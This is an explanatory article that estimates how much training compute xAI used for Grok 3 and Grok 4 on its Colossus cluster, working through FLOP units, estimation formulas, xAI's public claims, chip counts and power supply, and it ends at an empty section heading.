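# How Much Compute Trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on xAI's Colossus Cluster

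## Training compute and the Grok models

Grok is a family of large language models from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters, by running examples through it and correcting them slightly each time. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run that produced it. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on Colossus, its cluster of Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, but has not published the training compute of either model. The available figures are outside estimates based on chip counts, dates and public remarks.

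Training compute covers the final run only. Before that run, a developer also pays for trial runs, synthetic data and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. It puts the shares for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, at 12.3% and 22.6%. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of the computation itself is probably somewhat higher. If xAI resembles these companies, most of its research computing is not counted in the training compute of its models.

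The models and the cluster arrived in this order:

- 13 August 2024: xAI releases Grok 2, along with a smaller version, in xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024).
- 2 September 2024: Musk posts that Colossus came online that weekend with 100,000 chips, after 122 days of work, as Fortune (2024) reported. Grok 2 was already out by then.
- 19 February 2025: xAI presents Grok 3 in xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), as a preview of a model "still in training".
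- 9 July 2025: xAI releases Grok 4 with xAI's *Grok 4* (2025).
- 2 February 2026: xAI becomes part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The date comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing.

### Operations, speeds and GPU-hours

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. Totals run to more than twenty digits, so people write them as numbers like 1e24, meaning a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Chips often multiply and add in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for the group's database of AI models, counts that instruction as two FLOP, as chip makers do when rating their products.

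FLOP/s is the number of operations that a chip or cluster performs each second. Chip makers usually write it as FLOPS, which is easily confused with the plural of FLOP. "989 teraFLOPS" on a data sheet means 989 trillion operations per second, or 9.89e14 FLOP/s.

A GPU-hour is one hour of time on one GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip used for training here, so ten GPUs running for a hundred hours use a thousand GPU-hours. The total includes time a chip spends waiting for data or sitting idle while engineers restart a crashed job, so GPU-hours are a good measure of what a run cost but only a rough measure of how much arithmetic it did. Newer chips also perform more operations per hour than older ones. For a cluster with several kinds of chip, analysts therefore count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined peak speed.

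The peak speed of an H100 depends on the number format. A number takes up 16 bits of memory in BF16 and 8 in FP8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process twice as many per second. NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8 for the SXM version of the chip, which Epoch AI assumes Colossus uses. An asterisk marks both figures as speeds "with sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip numbers when enough of them are zero, in a regular pattern. Estimates of training compute use the "dense" speed, without sparsity, which is half the listed figure according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page.

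| H100 version and format | Listed peak, with sparsity (teraFLOPS) | Dense peak (teraFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| SXM, BF16 | 1,979 | 989 |
| SXM, FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 |
| PCIe, BF16 | 1,513 | about 756 |
| PCIe, FP8 | 3,026 | 1,513 |

For the H100 SXM, 1,979 TFLOP/s is both the BF16 speed with sparsity and the dense FP8 speed. Using it as the dense BF16 speed doubles the compute estimate. Confusing the SXM chip with the slower PCIe version also causes errors. Denain and Wu use the SXM figure of 9.89e14 FLOP/s for BF16, but their FP8 figure of 1.513e15 is the dense speed of the PCIe card, about a quarter too low for an SXM chip. This has little effect on their results because only one model in their sample trained in FP8, but the error would be noticeable for a run the size of Grok 3.

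Epoch AI counts an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 operation, so the same chips running for the same number of days can yield up to twice the training compute if the developer uses FP8.

No training run gets near its chips' peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for results from other chips, and some calculations don't divide evenly among thousands of processors. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large distributed runs. An older Epoch AI guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, reports about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Denain and Wu assume only 15–35% for the pretraining of the Chinese models they examine, because those developers used the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but worse memory and slower links between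 chips.

### What happens in a training run

Pretraining is the first stage and usually uses the most compute. The model is trained on a huge amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict the next token. Almost all of its knowledge about the world comes from this stage. Pretraining compute is also easier to estimate because every token is handled the same way. It passes through the model, and the parameters are adjusted based on how wrong the prediction was.

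In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers to problems, and training adjusts it according to the reward each answer earns. For Grok 4, the rewards came largely from problems with checkable answers, at first mainly in mathematics and coding and later in many more fields. Much of the compute in this stage goes into generating the answers, and chip utilization is lower when generating text than when training on it. Denain and Wu therefore assume a utilization of 5–20% for RL in the main text of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. A GPU-hour of RL at 10% utilization performs a quarter as many operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining at 40%, so two stages that take equal chip time can differ greatly in FLOP.

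Epoch AI's total for a model includes the compute that went into any older model it was built on. Denain and Wu likewise count pretraining and everything after it as one final run.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Some of its layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters. The model's total parameter count can be several times larger, and all the parameters take up memory, but only the active ones add to the arithmetic.

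### Two formulas

Analysts estimate training compute either from the hardware or from the model. The hardware formula is

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days in BF16 at 40% utilization. The run takes 720,000 GPU-hours, or 2.59e9 GPU-seconds. At a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP per second each, the chips would perform 2.59e9 × 9.89e14 = 2.56e24 FLOP. At 40% utilization, they perform about 1.03e24 FLOP.

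Because the formula only multiplies, an error in any input changes the total by the same factor. Epoch AI's usual utilization range of 30% to 50% gives a total of 7.7e23 to 1.28e24 FLOP for this run. A factor-of-two error in the chip count or the number of days would change the total by more than that.

The parameter formula needs no information about chips at all:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

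The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter used to train on each token. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, the model multiplies by each active parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, for two operations per parameter. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on each layer's input, which is needed to pass the correction back to earlier layers. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six. The rule is approximate, and it fits pretraining much better than RL, where the model also uses forward passes to generate text.

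Suppose the invented model is a mixture-of-experts with 100 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. Its training compute would then be 6 × 2e10 × 8e12 = 9.6e23 FLOP, about 6% below the hardware estimate. The gap would close if the true utilization were 37% instead of 40%.

Comparing the two formulas mainly helps catch mistakes. If someone used all 100 billion parameters instead of the active 20 billion, the result would be 4.8e24 FLOP. That is nearly twice what the 1,000 chips could have done in 30 days at full speed, so one of the inputs would have to be wrong.

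Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by counting the model's operations, because the hardware formula usually requires a guess about utilization. This is hard to do for Grok 3 and Grok 4 because xAI's launch posts don't include parameter or token counts. Epoch AI based its estimates for Grok 2 and Grok 3 on training time, available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk.

Epoch AI considers a training compute estimate accurate to within a factor of 3, with 90% confidence, if utilization is the only assumed input. The margin can widen to a factor of about 31 if the training time and hardware are also guesses.

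When almost nothing about a model is public, researchers can fall back on estimating its training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute was known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It did not use the method for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. The method is therefore poorly suited to Grok 4, which is a reasoning model.

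### Why outsiders estimate

xAI could settle the matter with one number per model. It is an unusually closed company in this respect, though it has company. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. xAI, which they assessed on Grok 3, got 14 points and tied with the image-generation company Midjourney for last place. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, and training compute was among the topics on which developers disclosed least. Some had even stopped reporting it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a figure of 6.00e23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025.

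The missing numbers matter most to forecasters. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows roughly 5x a year, and it lists Grok 4 as the largest known run to date. A point at the end of a trend line affects the slope more than a point in the middle, so an error in Grok 4's estimated compute would skew forecasts for later models. Epoch AI also expects tens to hundreds of models to exceed 1e26 FLOP by 2030.

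Regulators also need compute figures, because the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 1e25 FLOP and someone has to work out which models exceed it when their developers don't report. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* argues that consistent reporting would let researchers tell how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from better algorithms.

Epoch AI calculated its figures for the electricity, water and money that went into Grok 4 from an estimated number of H100-hours. The group warns that this number is based largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague".

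## What xAI said about compute

xAI and Musk described the compute behind Grok 3 and Grok 4 in multiples, such as ten times an earlier model or "an order of magnitude" (about ten times) more than before. To turn a multiple into a number of operations, an outsider needs to know what it multiplies, and xAI often left that open.

The launch posts on xAI's website preserve the company's exact words, but the rest of the record is less complete. Musk announced on X in January 2025 that Grok 3's pretraining had ended, and Shilov quoted his post in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* for Tom's Hardware. xAI presented Grok 3 on a livestream on the night of 17 February. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025), CBS News and Buntz (2025), in *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3*, paraphrased the remarks about compute, and their paraphrases differ.

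The Grok 4 livestream of 9 July is better documented. A podcast episode, Elon Musk Thinking's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), has a machine transcript, but it numbers the speakers instead of naming them and misspells Grok as "Grock", "GROC" and occasionally "Growth". Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, names the speakers and gives cleaner quotations.

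| Date | Speaker | Statement | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Musk | "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2" | Grok 3's pretraining, against Grok 2 | X post, quoted by Shilov |
| 17 February 2025 | Musk and xAI engineers | 10 to 15 times, or more than 10 times (paraphrases) | Training compute or the power of the cluster, depending on the report | Livestream, reported by SiliconANGLE, CBS News and Buntz |
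| 19 February 2025 | xAI | "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" | Grok 3's training, against unnamed models | xAI's launch post |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | RL "at pretraining scale" | Grok 4's RL, in an unstated unit | xAI's launch post |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | "increased the compute efficiency of our training by 6x" | Efficiency, not an amount of compute | xAI's launch post |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously" | Probably RL, with no stated baseline | xAI's launch post |
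| 9 July 2025 | xAI | RL appears as large as pretraining | Grok 4's two training stages, in an unclear unit | Opening slide of the livestream |
| 9 July 2025 | Musk | "It's 100 times more training than Grok 2" | All of Grok 4's training, against Grok 2 | Livestream, quoted by Buntz |
| 9 July 2025 | Jimmy Ba, xAI co-founder | Ten times more RL compute than "any of the models out there" | Grok 4's RL, against other models | Livestream, transcribed by Elon Musk Thinking |

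### Baseline, stage and unit

The meaning of each multiple depends on what xAI was comparing the model with, which stage of training the claim covers, and what unit it is in. The unit is the easiest to overlook, because people in the industry use "compute" to mean the number of operations, GPU-hours, or the size of a cluster.

If a company builds a cluster ten times as powerful as its last one and trains a model on it for half as long, it can truthfully advertise ten times the compute, but at the same utilization the training run uses only five times as many operations. Comparing GPU-hours can also mislead, because the number of operations per hour depends on the chip and the training stage.

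Reports of the Grok 3 livestream differ in this way. According to SiliconANGLE, xAI's researchers said they had trained Grok 3 with 10 to 15 times more compute power than Grok 2. CBS News reported that Grok 3 surpassed the "computer power" of Grok 2 by more than 10 times, which is ambiguous. Buntz applied the number to the hardware, writing that Colossus was ten times more powerful than xAI's previous supercomputer and that Musk said the real value could be closer to 15.

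SiliconANGLE's version of the "10" is probably correct, because Musk had already used the same multiple for pretraining in January. The "15" is less certain, because it may not apply to the training run if Musk was talking about the cluster, as Buntz reported.

Musk also called Grok 3 "an order of magnitude more capable" than Grok 2 that night, according to Buntz. This is easy to confuse with the claims about compute, but it describes how good the model is, and nobody can convert it into FLOP.

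The training stage matters less for Grok 3, but still matters a little. Musk's January post covers only pretraining. By the launch, xAI had also trained a reasoning version with RL "at an unprecedented scale", and both Grok 3 and its smaller version were still in training. xAI gave no number for this RL and did not say whether the launch post's "10x" includes it. If the RL was small compared with pretraining, the total is only slightly above what the January post implies.

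The baseline also changed between January and February, from Grok 2 to "previous state-of-the-art models". xAI didn't name those models, but the natural candidates are Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the same post compares with Grok 3 in its benchmark table.

xAI can't have meant DeepSeek-V3, because ten times its training compute would put Grok 3 barely above Grok 2. By Buntz's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model with about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, or about 3.5e24 FLOP at 35% utilization in BF16.

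### The 200 million GPU-hours

Many accounts of Grok 3 give a more specific number, 200 million GPU-hours, but its origin is unclear. It would be more useful than any of the multiples if xAI had plainly stated it.

*Elon Musk's Grok 3* (Sharma, 2025) used the figure of 200 million GPU-hours on 10 January, more than five weeks before the launch, and gave no source. In February, Buntz wrote that Grok 3 "reportedly" consumed around that many. After the launch, Smartprix attributed the figure to xAI in a headline, *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours*, although the evidence had not improved. xAI's launch post contains no GPU-hour figure, and neither Sharma nor Buntz quotes anyone at the company giving one.

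The number was published by 10 January, so it can't include the training xAI did between then and the launch. At most, it covers pretraining and whatever else xAI had finished by that date.

The figure of 200 million GPU-hours is also suspiciously round. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach it in 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. Someone at xAI may have disclosed the total, but an outsider could equally have multiplied the well-known chip count by a guess at the duration. In that case, the total would not be independent evidence of the chip count or the duration.

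Sharma's article also gives an energy figure that is inconsistent with 200 million GPU-hours. It equates the electricity used to pretrain Grok 3 with 7% of a nuclear reactor's monthly output, or about 50 gigawatt-hours for a typical one-gigawatt reactor. Epoch AI's assumptions about Colossus imply roughly 1.3 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour, including cooling and networking. At that rate, 200 million GPU-hours would need about 250 gigawatt-hours. The chips alone, running at their full 700 watts, would need 140 gigawatt-hours.

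The energy figure is probably the wrong one. Fifty gigawatt-hours would cover only about 40 million GPU-hours, and at 40% utilization in BF16, that would give Grok 3 about twice the training compute of Grok 2, not ten times. So 200 million GPU-hours may well be roughly right for the pretraining run, but it shouldn't be cited as a disclosure by xAI.

### Grok 4 and reinforcement learning

In its launch post for Grok 4, xAI wrote that it had used Colossus, "our 200,000 GPU cluster", to run RL "at pretraining scale". The phrase could mean that the RL run used as many chips as pretraining, as many GPU-hours, or as many operations. Matching the number of chips is the weakest of these claims, since a developer could do it by running RL on the whole cluster for only a week, but the post's wording doesn't rule it out.

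The opening slide of the livestream goes further and seems to show Grok 4 with the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3 and an equal amount of RL on top. Taken literally, this rules out a brief RL run on a large cluster, but it doesn't show whether the two amounts are equal in GPU-hours or in operations. GPU-hours seem more likely, since companies schedule and pay for chip time, and the operations in an RL run are harder to count.

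Musk said on the livestream that Grok 4 was based on "version six of our foundation model", meaning the pretrained model that later stages build on, and that a seventh version was still in training. He didn't say whether version six was also the basis for Grok 3. Epoch AI counts compute inherited from an older model, so the total for Grok 4 is the same whether xAI reused Grok 3's pretraining or repeated it with a run of the same size. Further pretraining on top of Grok 3 would raise the total.

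The launch post's last claim, "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", has no stated baseline, and readers interpreted it differently. A week after the launch, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* applies the multiple to all of training, saying that the new model took over an order of magnitude more processing power to train than the previous version.

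The Information's reading fits the text better. The sentence ends a passage headed "Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning", which is almost entirely about reinforcement learning. The reading also fits what xAI's Tony Wu said on the livestream. He said there were "two types of training compute". The step from Grok 2 to Grok 3 had been in pretraining, and Buntz quotes him as saying that for Grok 4 the company was "putting a lot of compute into reasoning and RL".

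Jimmy Ba's claim of ten times more RL compute than "any of the models out there" sounds like a comparison with OpenAI and Google, and Buntz reported it that way. But developers disclose little about training compute in general, and xAI had no obvious way to measure how much its competitors used for RL. It did know how much RL compute it had used for Grok 3, which was also among the models available, so Ba and The Information may have been describing the same ratio.

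xAI attributed the 6x gain in compute efficiency to "new infrastructure and algorithmic work" together and gave no breakdown, so the hardware formula for Grok 4's compute can't include the 6x as a multiplier. Better infrastructure can raise utilization, which increases the FLOP total because the same chips perform more operations per hour. A better algorithm improves the model by the same amount with fewer operations, so its share of the gain adds nothing to the total. The gain does suggest caution in using a utilization figure from an older RL run to estimate Grok 4's RL compute from GPU-hours.

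Musk also said on the livestream that Grok 4 Heavy scales up "test time compute" by roughly an order of magnitude. In this version, several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel and compare answers. Test-time compute is what a model uses to answer a question after training has finished, so it adds nothing to the training total.

### Why 100 times is not ten times ten

Musk's claim of "100 times more training than Grok 2" is the largest number xAI has given. He based it on his statement on the livestream that the company had increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The claim would be right if both steps had increased total training tenfold.

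But by Wu's account, the first tenfold increase was in pretraining and the second was in RL. Together they would have multiplied total compute by less than a hundred, because each increase applied to only part of the total.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0e25 FLOP to train. If that is right, ten times as much gives 3.0e26 for Grok 3's pretraining. If RL added a tenth of that, or 3.0e25, Grok 3's total was 3.3e26. Grok 4 would then have the same 3.0e26 of pretraining and ten times the RL, also 3.0e26, for a total of 6.0e26. That is 20 times Grok 2's compute but only 1.8 times Grok 3's.

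This account is consistent with the slide, The Information's reading and, roughly, the "over an order of magnitude" in the launch post. It contradicts only Musk's statement. The simpler explanation seems to be that he loosely multiplied two rounded numbers. He may instead have counted efficiency gains as extra compute, though nothing in his remarks indicates this. If each RL operation counts six times, the same example comes to 2.1e27, or 70 times Grok 2.

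### How much the wording changes the totals

The Grok 3 estimate depends little on which baseline xAI meant. Ten times Grok 2's training compute is 3.0e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o at 3.8e25 FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6e25, so ten times those models would be 3.8e26 or 3.6e26. Changing the baseline from "Grok 2" to "previous state-of-the-art models" therefore raises the estimate by at most 27% if the baseline is one of these two models. Epoch AI derived the GPT-4o and Claude figures from benchmark scores and labels them low-precision, so the uncertainty in each figure is larger than the gap between the baselines.

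The choice of multiple has a larger effect on the estimate. Fifteen times Grok 2's compute, the top of the range reported from the livestream, is 4.5e26 FLOP, compared with 3e26 at ten times. Epoch AI estimates 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3.

xAI's statements about Grok 4 are far more ambiguous than those about Grok 3. The totals below all assume 3.0e26 FLOP of pretraining and differ only because xAI's statements about RL can be interpreted in different ways.

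| Reading of the Grok 4 claims | RL compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL equals pretraining in operations | 3.0e26 | 6.0e26 | 20 |
| RL equals pretraining in GPU-hours, at a quarter of the utilization | 7.5e25 | 3.75e26 | 12.5 |
| RL is ten times Grok 3's, if Grok 3's was 1% of its pretraining | 3.0e25 | 3.3e26 | 11 |
| All training is 100 times Grok 2's | 2.7e27 | 3.0e27 | 100 |

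The first two rows are both fair readings of the same slide. The second is based on assumed utilization of 40% in pretraining and 10% in RL. Switching between them changes the RL compute by a factor of four and Grok 4's total by a factor of 1.6, a much larger effect than changing the baseline has on Grok 3.

The 1% in the third row is only an illustration, because xAI has never published how much RL compute it used for Grok 3. Without that figure, The Information's "ten times" is hard to use. If Grok 3's RL compute was 10% of its pretraining compute, the third row would be identical to the first.

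In the last row, RL would have to be nine times as large as pretraining, which conflicts with the slide however its units are interpreted. The totals in the table differ by a factor of about nine, and each is based on a statement xAI or Musk made on the same day.

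## Counting the Colossus chips available for each run

xAI had about 100,000 chips in Memphis while it pretrained Grok 3 and about 200,000 for most of its work on Grok 4. Those counts are fairly secure, but the hardware formula needs something narrower: the number of chips that worked on the run itself. A chip adds nothing to the run if it is still on order, sitting in a rack without power, or busy with another experiment. Companies that announce a cluster's size rarely specify which chips they are counting.

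### From 100,000 chips to 230,000

The first count came from Musk's post of 2 September 2024, which announced a "100k H100 training cluster online" (reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). Musk added that it would double to 200,000 chips within months, including 50,000 of the newer H200s. "Online" could mean that every chip was computing, or only that xAI had switched the cluster on. Two people with knowledge of the chip order and the site's power supply told The Information that fewer than half the chips were running. Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone*, which also relies on unnamed sources, reported that all 100,000 first ran at the same time in the last week of September.

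NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, gave the same total on 28 October and described the doubling as still in progress. Kennedy (2024) toured the building in late 2024 and described four halls of 25,000 GPUs each in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*. Supermicro, which supplied servers for the cluster, sponsored the piece, and Musk's team approved it. Kennedy couldn't open a server because they were all running training jobs, so his account is useful evidence that the cluster was working, but he presumably got the total from his hosts.

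xAI then doubled the cluster in 92 days, by its own account. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company dates the full 200,000 to February 2025, 276 days after it broke ground. The first phase took 122 days, so the two phases add up to only 214 and leave 62 days unexplained. Probably xAI didn't start the second phase as soon as it finished the first. If it had, it would have reached 200,000 chips on about 3 December. Counting back 92 days from early February gives a start in early November, roughly when NVIDIA described the expansion as under way.

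Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives the best outside breakdown by chip type. This timeline, built from satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and regulatory filings, lists 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s on 17 February 2025. xAI calls all 200,000 H100s, which seems to be shorthand. The difference hardly affects a compute estimate, because an H200 has more and faster memory than an H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI therefore counts the mix as 200,000 H100-equivalents. Hetzner described the H200 as roughly twice as powerful as the H100, and using that as a conversion rate would give 250,000.

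The last addition was about 30,000 GB200s, from Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. Epoch AI dates them to 22 July 2025 and counts each as about 2.5 H100s, for a total of 276,000 H100-equivalents. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave nearly the same mix that September. The company's own later total, in SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), is slightly lower, at "over 220,000".

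| Date | Chips | Who gave the count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI | Estimated capacity |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | Musk | Announced as online |
| Late September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | Unnamed sources, in Semafor | Running at the same time |
| 28 October 2024 | 100,000 of the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) | NVIDIA | In the cluster, which was training Grok |
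| February 2025 | 200,000 | xAI | The cluster at "full scale" |
| 17 February 2025 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | Epoch AI | Online |
| 22 July 2025 | The same, plus 30,000 GB200s | Epoch AI | Online |
| 6 May 2026 | Over 220,000 of all three types | SpaceXAI | Leased to Anthropic |

### Power in late 2024

When Musk made his announcement, the grid could not have powered 100,000 H100s at the site. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment for that many chips needs 139 megawatts (MW), before cooling. In July, the site had only 8 MW, from a substation that could deliver up to 50 MW. xAI had asked for 150 MW. Sink (2024), the general counsel of the Memphis utility MLGW, wrote on 1 August that supplying this much would first require grid upgrades. xAI had chosen to build the new substation itself.

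Gas turbines made up most of the difference. A week before Musk's post, Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024), in *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, counted at least 18 at the site with the help of satellite images. Four could produce 16 MW each and the other 14 reportedly 2.5 MW, for a total of about 100 MW. The writers were local campaigners and their lawyers, who wanted the county to act against the turbines, so they had more reason to overstate the capacity than to understate it. The 2.5 MW figure is the least reliable part of the total because it came from an X user who had studied satellite images.

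At 139 MW per 100,000 chips, 100 MW would run about 72,000. Adding the full 50 MW that the old substation could deliver would power all 100,000, with little left for cooling. xAI had three more turbines on site that were not yet operating, and Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* reports that xAI eventually used as many as 35 turbines. So it is doubtful that all 100,000 chips could run on 2 September, but quite plausible that they could a few weeks later, as Semafor reported.

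The larger grid connection came too late for Grok 3's pretraining. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, approved the 150 MW on 7 November, according to WKMS's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). TVA's board must approve any industrial customer that uses more than 100 MW, according to *TVA dismisses community concerns, approves power agreement for controversial xAI facility* (2024), a press release from the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project.

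Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty*, reported that the approved power was still not online as of a 7 January 2025 city council meeting, around the time Grok 3's pretraining ended. xAI was running temporary generators. MLGW was still reviewing a second request for 150 MW, which xAI would need for a cluster of 200,000 chips.

xAI also installed Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries. They generate no power, so they did not raise the number of chips that xAI could run for months on end. Their job was to smooth out demand. Thousands of chips start calculating together and then pause together to exchange results, and Kennedy wrote that the resulting swings, which last milliseconds, were hard on the installation until xAI put batteries in between.

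### Whether the chips worked as one machine

A fully powered cluster can still be split among many small jobs. To pretrain one model on 100,000 chips, xAI had to keep them synchronized. Each chip processes its share of the data, and then the chips combine their results before any can continue, so a single broken chip or cable can hold up all the others.

Kennedy found that every GPU in Colossus had its own 400-gigabit network card, and NVIDIA described three tiers of switches connecting the whole cluster. NVIDIA also reported that the network maintained 95% data throughput while training Grok, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet at that scale. The 95% figure describes how well data moved between chips and is separate from the utilization in the hardware formula, so a cluster with a network that good could still use only a third of its chips' peak speed.

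The software was a bigger problem at first. A member of the team that built the training software told an xAI staff meeting in February 2026 that the chips had arrived before the software was ready (transcribed in *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, 2026). When the team reached about 30,000 chips, it found that the program wasn't working properly and had to rewrite almost half of it. Network links kept dropping out and GPUs kept failing, but each training step needed the whole cluster to stay synchronized for about five seconds. He said the team did get it working.

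This is the most direct evidence that xAI trained Grok 3 on close to the full cluster. It comes from an employee speaking more than a year later, at what was partly a recruiting event, and he gave no dates. He said the team wanted 100,000 chips running in lockstep and that it had succeeded, but he didn't quite say that all 100,000 ran throughout. Some chips will also have been out for repair or held as spares at any given time.

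### The ceiling for Grok 3

Musk's announcement of the cluster and his January post give a start and an end for Grok 3's pretraining on the full cluster. From 2 September to 2 January is 122 days. The most chip time that 100,000 GPUs could provide in that period is

100,000 × 122 × 24 = 293 million GPU-hours

or about 290 million, given that the exact end date is uncertain.

By coincidence, xAI also took 122 days to build the first phase. NVIDIA, Musk, and Teslarati's summary of the Grok 3 launch all used the number for construction. Some accounts of Grok 3 instead give it as the length of the training run, though nobody at xAI has said that pretraining took 122 days. The mistake may have lasted because it produces almost exactly the right ceiling, but these accounts then treat the ceiling as the amount xAI used.

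The reported 200 million GPU-hours, or about 83 days of the full cluster, would be 68% of the ceiling. To use that many hours and end on 2 January, pretraining would have to start by about 11 October and keep every chip reserved until the end. That start date is consistent with NVIDIA's statement on 28 October that the cluster was already training "the extremely large Grok model". It would also leave several weeks in September and early October for power problems and the software rewrite.

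The ceiling itself depends on when the whole cluster became usable:

| Assumption | Chips | Days | Maximum GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip available from 2 September | 100,000 | 122 | 293 million |
| Every chip available from about 25 September, as in Semafor | 100,000 | 99 | 238 million |
| Only enough power for 72,000 chips throughout | 72,000 | 122 | 211 million |
| Pretraining began on 28 October | 100,000 | 66 | 158 million |

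The reported 200 million fits under the first three ceilings, but only barely under the third. It does not fit if pretraining began on the day of NVIDIA's press release, but NVIDIA's wording implies that the run had begun earlier. Fitting under the ceilings does not confirm the 200 million, since 150 million would fit just as well.

Pretraining might also have begun before September on part of the cluster. NVIDIA reported that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived, and Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 H100-equivalents were available on 11 August. Running them all until 2 September would add 13 million GPU-hours, raising the ceiling by less than 5%. Since the software was failing at 30,000 chips, much of the earliest work was probably testing.

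A larger uncertainty is how much of the cluster's time went to other jobs. The ceiling includes every job on Colossus, and xAI also needed chips for experiments and for the smaller version of Grok 3. If the main run took 200 million GPU-hours, at most 93 million remained for everything else, including idle time.

### Why the 200,000 chips belong to Grok 4

Colossus had 200,000 chips by the time xAI presented Grok 3 in February 2025, and the company advertised the two together. Assuming that xAI trained Grok 3 on all 200,000 from the start of September would give a ceiling of 586 million GPU-hours, twice the actual ceiling.

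But pretraining ended in early January, and xAI dates the full cluster to February. Shilov also linked Musk's January post to the 100,000-chip cluster, although he inferred this from the timing. Mathews, writing the same week, still gave the facility's size as 100,000 GPUs.

Some of the second 100,000 chips may have joined before pretraining ended, since xAI could have turned on some racks before installing the rest. But 50,000 extra chips training Grok 3 for the final 30 days would have added only 36 million GPU-hours, about 12% of the ceiling. Even that is unlikely, because xAI was still waiting for its first large grid connection.

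The new chips could have contributed to Grok 3 after pretraining, since xAI was still training the model at its launch. Epoch AI says the company reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs" around then. The plural "jobs" leaves it unclear whether one job used that many GPUs or several did together. Either way, these chips came too late for the pretraining that Musk compared with Grok 2.

For Grok 4, the larger number is the right one, because xAI used it in the launch post and the cluster had been that size for about five months when the model came out. It is the size of the cluster, not the number of chips used in the run. The 30,000 GB200s probably contributed little to the run, since Epoch AI dates them to 13 days after the release, though some may have been running earlier.

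### The mixed chips and the lease to Anthropic

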